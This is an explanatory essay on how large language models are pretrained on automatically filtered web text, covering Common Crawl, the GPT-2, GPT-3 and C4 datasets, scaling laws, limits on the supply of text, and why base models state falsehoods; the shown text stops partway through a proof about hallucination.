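# Training language models on web text that no one has curated: why it scales and what flaws it causes

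## What is unsupervised training on web text, and how unfiltered is the text?

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots, coding assistants and most other AI systems that work with language run on one. Developers build these models in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the web. Nobody labels those documents, and almost nobody reads them. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this kind of training as the standard starting point for developing language systems.

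Nearly every well-known language model learned from web text that software had already cut heavily, often by around nine-tenths or more. The common description of this text as "unfiltered" is therefore mostly wrong, though "unsupervised" is roughly right for the training method.

### Predicting the next token

Models read and predict tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A common word is usually a single token, and a rare one breaks into several. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built that vocabulary starting from the 256 possible values of a byte, so GPT-2 could assign a probability to any string of characters, including misspellings, computer code and gibberish.

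Take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat." One step of training on it goes like this:

1. The training software splits the sentence into tokens and feeds the model the opening, "The cat sat on the".
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from the lecture slides of Waterloo NLP, "mat" gets 0.5, "bench" 0.3 and "dog" 0.01, and the remaining tokens share what is left.
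3. The software looks up the true next token. It is already there in the text: "mat".
4. The software computes the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token. With natural logarithms, −log 0.5 is about 0.69. If the sentence had ended in "bench" the loss would have been 1.20, and for "dog" 4.61. A correct prediction made with complete certainty has a loss of zero.
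5. An algorithm called gradient descent changes the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers, 1.5 billion of them in GPT-2) by a tiny amount each, in the direction that lowers the loss.

Just before the probabilities, the network produces one raw score per token. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus a target, which is 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. So the update pushes the score of "mat" up with a strength of 0.5, the score of "bench" down with 0.3 and the score of "dog" down with 0.01. If the text had continued with "dog", the update would have pushed its score up with a strength of 0.99. A surprising continuation therefore produces a much stronger update than an expected one, whether the surprise comes from new information or from rubbish.

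In practice the software does this for every position in the text at once and averages over a large batch. Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, which works out at more than 90,000 updates.

Written as a formula, the model breaks the probability of a whole text of n tokens into a chain of next-token predictions:

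p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the negative average is the training loss, which is the model's cross-entropy on the text:

L = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

What does making this number small do to the model? Suppose that a certain opening appears on 100 web pages, and that 70 of them continue one way and 30 another. A model that gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 on that token. A model that splits them evenly has 0.69. One that bets 0.99 on the majority has 1.39, because it pays so heavily on the other 30 pages. The minimum lies exactly at the proportions in the text, and this holds in general. If q is the distribution in the data and p the model's, then

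H(q, p) = H(q) + D(q ‖ p)

where H(q, p) is the cross-entropy, H(q) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce, and D(q ‖ p) measures how far p is from q and reaches zero only when the two are equal. Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models*, put the same point in words: given enough cases with the same opening and different continuations, the model learns the distribution.

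The training calculation does not depend on whether a page is accurate or kind, and a token of spam counts as much as any other token. If a true sentence and a false one appear equally often in the same context, the model learns to give them the same probability.

Real models only approach this minimum. Most long openings occur once or never in the training text, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Radford and colleagues found that even the largest GPT-2 still underfit its data. The match also depends on context. OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), because the model adapts to the style and content of the opening a user supplies. One should expect this from a system trained to predict how a given opening continues.

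### Why the method has two names

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. To build a program that recognises favourable reviews, for instance, a developer pays someone to mark thousands of sentences as positive or negative. CoQA, a reading comprehension test, comes with more than 127,000 labelled training examples. GPT-2 used none of them but still scored 55 on F1, a measure out of 100 of how much its answers overlapped with the reference answers. That score matched or beat three of the four baseline systems that Radford and colleagues compared it with.

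"Unsupervised" refers to this absence of labels, and the word appears in the title of the GPT-2 paper. Meta AI's post *Self-supervised learning* calls the term ill-defined and misleading, since it suggests that the learning has no supervision at all. Next-token prediction gets a great deal of feedback, because the software can check a guess against every token in the text. The newer term is "self-supervised", because the data supplies its own answers. Stanford University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* uses the newer term, but the older one is still used, and both describe the procedure above.

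Radford and colleagues argued that predicting text can teach a model to translate or answer questions, because labelled examples of these tasks can be written as text. A translation example becomes an instruction to translate into French, followed by an English sentence and its French translation. The supervised loss on that example is the ordinary next-token loss counted over the French words only, so a model that predicted everything perfectly would also perform the task perfectly. They called this a slightly toy setting, and in preliminary experiments learning was much slower than with explicit supervision. But the web does contain such examples by accident. In one page of GPT-2's training text, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" says it sounds somewhat better in French, and then gives the French.

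Both names refer to who provides the answers during training, not to how the documents were filtered. Next-token prediction on a library that scholars had picked book by book would still be self-supervised. For most models, filtering starts with text from one archive.

### What Common Crawl collects

Common Crawl is a small Californian non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz, who had just left Google, founded it in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of data that only large search companies had. Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla Foundation study. He also reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 used some filtered version of the archive.

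Common Crawl publishes its data as separate crawls. The latest ran from 6 to 19 November 2026 and holds 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, or 382.14 tebibytes uncompressed, according to *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About a third of the addresses, 767.9 million, were new to the archive. Most of this data is page code. Many developers start from the extracted plain text files, which come to 6.03 tebibytes compressed.

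No crawler can fetch everything, so Common Crawl has to prioritize. Its staff told Baack that it keeps a database of addresses (about 25 billion in August 2023) and ranks web domains by harmonic centrality. To score a domain, one finds the shortest path of links to it from every other domain and adds up the inverses of the path lengths. A direct link adds 1, and a path of two links adds a half. Domains that many others link to, directly or through a few steps, score highest, and the crawler takes more pages from them. The system then adds or subtracts points depending on when it last fetched a page, and adjusts the cut-off until it reaches the planned number of pages. The engineer preferred harmonic centrality to other measures because link spam distorts it less.

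Even the rawest public text is a biased sample, though no one has read it to judge its content. The crawler takes only some of the pages on a site. It obeys robots.txt, the file that site owners use to tell crawlers which pages to skip, and The New York Times and Facebook use that file to block it from most or all of their pages. It runs from the United States, so a site with several language versions may serve it the English one. The staff reject the common claim that the archive contains the entire web. But the archive does include millions of news articles that readers typically have to pay for, according to a November 2025 investigation by The Atlantic, summarised in PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

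The organisation deliberately keeps hate speech in its data. Its director told Baack in an interview that somebody measuring how common hate speech is in a given country needs the hateful pages, and that sorting content is up to the people who use the data. Spam is the one exception, and the only case in which staff step in by hand. In 2011 the organisation defended keeping spam too, since people who build spam filters need it, but it now works to avoid spam, partly because networks of linked junk pages can trap a crawler.

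This policy makes sense for an archive, but it leaves the cleaning to whoever trains a model. Common Crawl says that third parties typically filter its data before it reaches language models. Baack went further in 2024, writing that developers never train generative AI on the archive directly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) has since provided an exception by comparing models trained on an unfiltered pool from Common Crawl with models trained on filtered subsets of it, though these were experiments with up to 7 billion parameters.

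### Degrees of filtering in GPT-2, GPT-3 and C4

Raw crawl is text extracted from web pages with nothing removed for quality or content. Automatic filtering uses rules or trained classifiers to remove documents without a person reading them. In human curation, people select, label, correct or write the text. The training sets of three early and influential models show how developers combine these.

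GPT-2's training text came closest to human curation. Radford and colleagues found serious quality problems in their initial experiments with Common Crawl, and an earlier team had complained of documents that were mostly unintelligible. Having people filter a full web scrape would have been "exceptionally expensive", so they relied on judgements people had already made. They collected every outgoing link on Reddit, a large discussion site, that had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's tally of votes. This gave them 45 million links. After they removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages and did some heuristic cleaning, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they named WebText.

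These pages were "curated/filtered by humans", as OpenAI put it, only in the limited sense that people had voted on links to them in discussions. OpenAI took the votes only as a sign that people had found a page interesting, educational or funny. Nobody was judging whether the page was accurate or fit to train a model. Software did the rest of the filtering, and it missed some text. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, which documents the steps for a later public imitation, lists the removal of non-English pages among them, yet Brown and colleagues report that about 10 megabytes of French remained. That was 0.025% of the text, and GPT-2 learned from it to translate between French and English to some extent.

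For GPT-3, OpenAI needed far more text than it could get from pages Reddit users had voted for, so it returned to Common Crawl and filtered it with a classifier. Brown and colleagues took 41 monthly portions from 2016 to 2019, totaling 45 terabytes of compressed text, and kept the documents that most resembled a set of reference texts they considered good. These included books, Wikipedia and WebText, so Reddit users' votes indirectly influenced the selection of pages that none of them had voted on. Brown and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) puts the share discarded at about 98.7%.

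Brown and colleagues then mixed in four smaller collections, which brought the total to about 499 billion tokens. They sampled the Reddit links, Wikipedia and one of two book collections more often than their size would warrant, and the other book collection, Books2, somewhat less often:

| Source | Share of tokens collected | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 82% | 60% |
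| Reddit links (WebText2) | 4% | 22% |
| Wikipedia | 0.6% | 3% |
| Books2 | 11% | 8% |
| Books1 | 2% | 8% |

Baack's statement that Common Crawl made up more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens refers to the "collected" column. In training, 60% of the examples came from Common Crawl, and the model went through Wikipedia more than three times while seeing less than half of the filtered crawl. These weights reflect people's judgement of the quality of the five collections, not of individual documents in them. Little could be checked afterwards. For example, the team wrote software to remove passages that overlapped with the tests they planned to use, but a bug made it miss some, and by the time they knew, retraining the model was too expensive.

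Google's C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, has no classifier for quality and no votes. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, started from the crawl of April 2019. Most of its extracted text, they wrote, was not natural language at all but gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates. They applied a handful of rules:

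- Keep a line only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark, and has at least three words.
- Drop any page with fewer than five sentences.
- Drop any page that contains a word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad" words.
- Drop any line with the word "Javascript", which usually comes from a warning to switch it on.
- Drop any page with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or with a curly bracket, which is a sign of computer code.
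- Where a run of three sentences occurs more than once in the whole collection, keep one copy.
- Drop any page that a language detector does not rate as English with a probability of at least 0.99.

A page of fluent, well-punctuated lies passes every one of these.

Raffel and colleagues also made a version of C4 that they labelled "unfiltered", which was 6.1 terabytes against C4's 745 gigabytes. They had still run it through the language detector, which they noted removes a good deal of non-language as well as foreign languages, so even this text was not raw crawl. Models trained on it did worse than models trained on C4 on all seven benchmarks they reported. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they scored 68.0 against 71.4. These were small models trained briefly, on about 34 billion tokens. The result shows that crude rules helped under those conditions, but leaves open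 what happens with much more computing.

Outsiders first inspected C4 thoroughly two years later, when Google had already trained several models on it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the English text contained 1.4 trillion tokens before the cleaning rules were applied and 156 billion after, in 365 million documents. The largest source of tokens was Google's patent search site, which nobody had set out to include. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many were probably machine-translated, some after text-recognition software had misread words in the scanned originals. C4 also contained nearly 34 million tokens from US military websites.

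In all three cases, software removed text based on surface features: punctuation, vocabulary, language, repetition, or resemblance to other text. People chose the rules, the reference texts and the mixing weights, and Reddit's users voted on links. But no one checked whether the web pages' claims were true, whether their authors were trustworthy, or whether a person had written them. Today's filters are more elaborate, but they still work mostly without anyone reading the pages.

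### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining on such text produces a base model. It continues documents, but as Baack notes, it does not reliably follow instructions and is very likely to reproduce problematic or unverified content from its training data. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, which adjusts the parameters set in pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant or agent. A Stanford University textbook divides this stage into instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good responses), preference alignment (training towards the answers that raters prefer) and reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which the model practises on tasks and gets a reward for success. Post-training brings back paid human work. To turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, OpenAI had workers write example answers and rank the system's responses from best to worst.

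## Why does doing without human curation let language models grow?

OpenAI could afford to have workers write and rank answers for ChatGPT because post-training needs far less text than pretraining. Nobody could do the same for the pretraining text itself. The argument for leaving people out of that stage runs like this:

1. Next-token prediction needs no labels, so any text will serve for training.
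2. A model's loss falls in a predictable way as developers add parameters and tokens, and for a given amount of computing the two should grow together.
3. A better model therefore needs more text. At current sizes it needs more than any workforce a developer could plausibly hire can read.
4. If a person had to approve every document, the amount of approved text would limit how large a model is worth training.

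This argument is only about quantity. Page for page, unread text is probably worse than text that someone has checked.

### How loss falls with parameters and tokens

Until 2022, developers mostly spent extra computing on larger models and left the amount of text at around 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, from the AI company DeepMind, had 280 billion. This approach matched an earlier scaling law (a formula for how loss depends on the size of a training run), under which a developer with ten times the computing should use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens.

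In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and concluded, contrary to the earlier work, that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computing, a model should have roughly 3.2 times as many parameters and train on roughly 3.2 times as many tokens. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of losses measured partway through long training runs, which are higher than the final loss of a run planned to be that short.

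They summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. E, written as H(q) in the earlier formula, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to the limited amount of text.

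The published constants turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fitting software stopped too early, and the constants it produced implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter. This contradicted the other two methods in the same paper. The corrected constants imply a ratio of about 20, which agrees with both methods.

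Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion with a model called Chinchilla, which used about the same computing as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Putting both models into the corrected formula shows where the loss came from:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
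| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, so 1% more parameters requires as much extra computation as 1% more tokens. For Gopher, the extra tokens would have lowered the loss nearly three times as much as the extra parameters. For Chinchilla, the two would have lowered it about equally, so no other split of the same computation would have done much better. Chinchilla's loss was only 0.03 lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

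Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. But *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that the estimate came from one family of models, one way of splitting text into tokens and one mixture of data, and that the best ratio may differ in other settings. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text.

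The small exponents matter more here than the exact ratio. Halving the loss that comes from limited text takes between six and seven times as many tokens, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 540 times as many. If every extra page adds to the cost of collecting text, developers soon can't afford these increases.

### Why developers now train far past 20 tokens per parameter

The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training, but does not account for the computing needed to use the model afterwards. The computing needed to generate each token rises roughly in proportion to a model's parameters, so a company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason developers deliberately "overtrain", or use more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*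 (2026) adds that overtraining also helps when a model makes many attempts at each problem, because each attempt takes less computing with a smaller model.

Developers now train many models on far more text than the rule recommends. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected parameter and token counts for 257 base models. Among ordinary models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter, or 52 times the rule's 20. Among those with 10 to 100 billion, it was 210. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

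For the largest models, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. Many of these models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters is active for any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 21 tokens per parameter, or about 670 per active parameter.

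### What it would cost to read the text

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens of training text, or about 15 trillion English words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need a billion hours to read them all, which is 500,000 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Paying readers $15 an hour would cost $15 billion.

This pays for a single reading at the pace of easy prose. It leaves no time to look up a doubtful claim or discuss with a colleague whether a page is offensive. It also assumes that every page is worth keeping, but curators have to read the pages they reject too. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* describes a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, of which one well-known set of automatic filters keeps 3.8 trillion. People would need about 12 billion hours to make that selection by reading the whole pool, at a cost of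 $180 billion.

People can check a sample to estimate how much spam a collection contains, but this doesn't find the spam outside the sample. They can also approve whole sources, such as a publisher's catalogue, instead of single documents. This takes much less work, but it provides only as much text as such sources contain, and it relies on each source's editors to do the checking.

Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if the data was of high quality. They also called for more inspection of datasets, because a larger scrape contains more toxic language and private information in total. But their own rule led to datasets so large that people can inspect only a tiny part of them.

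### What it would cost to write the text

Paying people to read training text would cost less than paying them to write it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed a person writes 30 words a minute, with practically no time for thought, research or editing. They set the wage at $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries, and ignored differences in quality.

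Even so, the estimated cost of writing the text was 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training for most of the models. Training cost here includes hardware and energy and, for a few models, staff salaries. The multiple was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from DeepSeek. At the same rates, the 15 trillion words in the example above would take 8.3 billion hours to write and cost about $32 billion.

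Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. Their method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopædia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing. The method overstates the cost in one respect, because it prices every word as if a person had typed it, and some web text is machine output, such as the machine-translated patents in C4. I doubt that this changes the order of magnitude for filtered text, but it would matter for raw crawl.

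Web text is cheap for developers because other people have already written it, usually for reasons unrelated to language models. Kandpal and Raffel examined ten companies and found that, at the rates they assumed, three would have had to spend more than their entire annual revenue to pay for their training text. They conclude that developers owe the writers compensation. Some publishers and social media platforms have signed licensing deals, but most people who write web pages get nothing.

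### Breadth

Text that no one has selected by hand is plentiful, and it covers things a curator would not have thought to include. The web has recipes, court rulings, repair manuals and arguments about football, and predicting the next token in each takes different knowledge. Being able to add, for example, helps a model predict the last line of a worked sum. GPT-2 was an early example of a model benefiting from unplanned coverage, since it learned some French from text left in its training data by accident.

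Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla only to predict tokens, and nobody built a training set for any of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. When given five worked examples at the start of each prompt, the model scored above 90% in international law, sociology, US foreign policy and high school government and politics. Its average over all subjects was 67.6%, compared with 34.5% for ordinary human raters and 89.8% for experts. Its gains over Gopher were uneven, and it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

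There is also some direct evidence that web text works better than hand-picked collections. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised in 2024) cites a 2023 study in which carefully filtered and deduplicated web text produced better models than curated corpora did. It also cites an experiment that varied the proportions of The Pile, a mixture of web text and human-curated sources. Performance rose substantially when the web's share was increased to between 40% and 70%. Both results concern text filtered by machine, so they are stronger evidence for doing without human curation than for doing without filtering.

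Choosing text by hand or by hand-written rules means guessing what a model will be used for. C4's rule against curly brackets, for example, threw out computer code as clutter. But according to Villalobos and colleagues, a 2023 study led by Niklas Muennighoff later found that adding code could make up for losing as much as 75% of the ordinary text.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the general version of this argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing then overtook the hand-built ones. On this view, human curation of training text is another way of adding expert knowledge by hand, so it should lose too. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*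 extends the idea to automatic filters, which in its experiments did worse than no filter once there was enough computing.

One objection is that language models are an odd example of Sutton's lesson, because they depend on human knowledge more than almost any earlier AI system. A chess program can produce as many games as its computers can handle by playing against itself, whereas a language model in pretraining learns from what people wrote. Kandpal and Raffel were not replying to Sutton, but they put a higher price on the human contribution than on the computing.

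The objection seems right about the inputs but less damaging to Sutton's practical advice. Sutton was criticizing researchers who design their own expertise into a system, which someone writing a web page about gardening does not do. Developers can still do better by spending on computing than by hiring people to select text. But the objection undermines the expectation that this can go on indefinitely, because computing gets cheaper every year and its supply grows much faster than that of human writing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold a year and the text on the web by 3%. Under the rule of equal growth, four times the computing calls for twice the tokens.

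### How much human text exists

The most widely used estimate of the supply is the one by Villalobos and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research group Epoch AI. They started from the size of Google's index, which they put at 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. Multiplying these gives around 440 trillion tokens. Their full simulation, which takes account of the uncertainty in each number, produced the following:

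| Collection | Median estimate (tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including pages that search engines don't index | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |

From filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. They then adjusted their estimate of the usable stock upwards, because developers can train on the same text more than once. Their 2024 summary puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. They expected this by 2025 if developers heavily overtrained their models, at 100 times the usual ratio of data to parameters.

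The paper's first version, in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It defined high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web text and human-curated material such as books and scientific papers, and estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, half of what the trillion-parameter model above needs. The later version raised the estimate about fivefold because filtered web text had been found to match curated text, and by another factor of two to five to account for training on the same text more than once. Most of the apparent gain in supply therefore came from no longer assuming that good training text must be curated by people.

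The estimate is now two years old, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* still used it in 2026, putting the stock at 200 to 500 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the central figure of 300 trillion. If that count doubled every year, it would reach the central figure in a little over three years, around 2029. Heavily overtraining small models uses relatively little of the stock. A model with 7 billion parameters needs only about 7 trillion tokens at the median ratio of 1,040 tokens per parameter. Stricter filtering makes the shortage come sooner. The 3.8 trillion tokens that survived the filters described earlier are less than a fifth of what the rule recommends for a model with a trillion parameters.

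### Training on the same text again

A developer who runs short can go through the text several times. One full pass is an epoch. Muennighoff's team proposed a formula in 2023 for how much the repeats are worth, and Huang and colleagues refined it in November 2026:

D = U · [1 + R\* · (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and D is the number of fresh tokens that would have helped the model as much. R\* determines how slowly repeats lose their value. Huang and colleagues found that it rises with the amount of unique text per parameter, and they estimate it at 14.6 for 100 unique tokens per parameter. With that value, four epochs are worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and sixteen about 10.4. Any number of epochs on the same text is worth at most 15.6 epochs of fresh text.

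The experiments stopped at four epochs and 778 million parameters, so the figures for more than four epochs are extrapolations. Within that range, repeating data worked well, and loss kept falling through the fourth epoch even for models with only 12.5 unique tokens per parameter.

Kim and colleagues tested much more repetition and found that the formula breaks down. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on computing. With standard settings, the loss on new text fell and then rose as the number of epochs grew, because the models were fitting the training documents too closely. The formula cannot produce that rise, because in it every repeat helps at least a little. Muennighoff's team had noticed the problem and left out most such runs when fitting the formula.

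Much of the damage was avoidable. Kim and colleagues raised the weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero during training, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Larger models then did steadily better. The researchers also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. By extrapolation, they estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss of an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. For an actual group of five models, with 1.4 billion parameters each, the figure was 3.75 times. Running five models for every answer takes a lot of computation, but a single small model trained partly on text generated by a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage.

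These experiments used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens, a tiny fraction of a real pretraining set, and their models had more parameters than most developers would pair with so little text. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves predict that the savings persist at larger scales, but no one has yet confirmed this with trillions of tokens. Even if the savings do persist, they only delay the shortage. If demand doubles every year, training for four epochs delays it by just under two years, and a fivefold saving by a little more than two.

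Developers have other options. They can keep enlarging models while the text stays fixed. Villalobos and colleagues expect this to deliver the equivalent of up to 100 times more computing before progress levels off. Developers can also change the model's design. Huang and colleagues tested a model that feeds the network's final internal state for each token into its input for the next, and it needed up to 47% less unique text to reach the same loss. A third option is to have models write the text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that trains generators to turn existing human documents into new training material that stays faithful to the originals.

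## Why do these models state falsehoods?

Training on more text lowers a model's loss, which means it predicts text better, but it can still state falsehoods for two main reasons. First, the training text contains false claims, and the model learns them. Second, even accurate text leaves out most facts about the world, so a model that has learned what a biography looks like can produce a convincing birth date for someone it has no information about. Researchers often call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Cleaner text would help with the false claims but do little about the missing facts.

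### Falsehoods in the text

Next-token training pushes a model to match how often each continuation appears in its training text, so where a false claim is the usual continuation, the model should produce it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls this an imitative falsehood and provides a test for it. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

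TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. The researchers tried an initial set on the largest GPT-3 and threw out the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model first. An answer counted as true if it stated nothing false, so "no comment" passed. The researchers therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

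The best result came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, which gave true answers to 58% of the questions. The human score was 94%, though it came from a single person, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet. With an ordinary question-answering prompt, GPT-3 did much worse, and its score fell as the model grew:

| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
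|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Lin and colleagues concluded that larger models were generally less truthful, but the table supports this only in a limited sense. The smallest model gave true but uninformative answers 22.8% of the time and the largest 2.2%, and this difference accounts for the whole decline in truthfulness. Larger models gave informative answers more often, and about a fifth of those answers were true at every model size.

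The multiple-choice version of the test is better evidence for the original claim, because a model can't avoid answering. Larger models did worse on it too, and none did significantly better than random guessing.

The drop in truthfulness with size may be partly a result of choosing questions that GPT-3 got wrong. On the 380 questions that nobody had tried on the model beforehand, the largest GPT-3 did slightly better than the second largest, though still worse than the smallest. But GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that was not used to choose the questions, also became less truthful with size. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these. Rewording the original questions made little difference, so the models evidently had trouble with the misconceptions rather than the phrasing.

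Newer models soon reversed the trend. In a later appendix, Lin and colleagues report gains from letting a model search the web, training it on human preferences, training it to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for honest answers, and filtering its pretraining text more heavily for scientific sources. The model trained to act as if prompted came from the AI company Anthropic, and it too got worse with size without that training. This suggests that the problem lay in base models and that fairly light further training could correct much of it.

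TruthfulQA is now of little use for comparing models. Other researchers found that test-taking tricks worked on the original multiple-choice format, so a new official version in 2025 paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human score on the new version. But it also reports that a very simple classifier could pick the correct answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the question, using six features of the answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negations. Negation helped most, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often some form of "no". The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a small language model, trained to choose between the answers without the question, reached 83%.

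Some of the reference answers are also wrong or out of date, as *HalluLens* (2025) notes. A high score today is therefore a poor measure of how truthful a model is, although the 2021 results are still good evidence that base models pick up common misconceptions.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a well-trained base model would make errors even if every page on the web were accurate. The proof links writing statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

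Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Now toss a coin. On heads, draw a statement from the same source as the training text, and on tails, pick one of the errors at random. The task of telling which of the two you have is called Is-It-Valid. Any language model can do this task, well or badly: accept the statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that

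err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms are:

- err, the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error;
- err_iiv, the share of Is-It-Valid cases that the model gets wrong;
- |V|/|E|, the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right;
- δ, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the source.

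This follows from the two mistakes the model can make. One is to accept an error. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the model accepts a tenth of all errors, it must generate them at least a tenth of the time.

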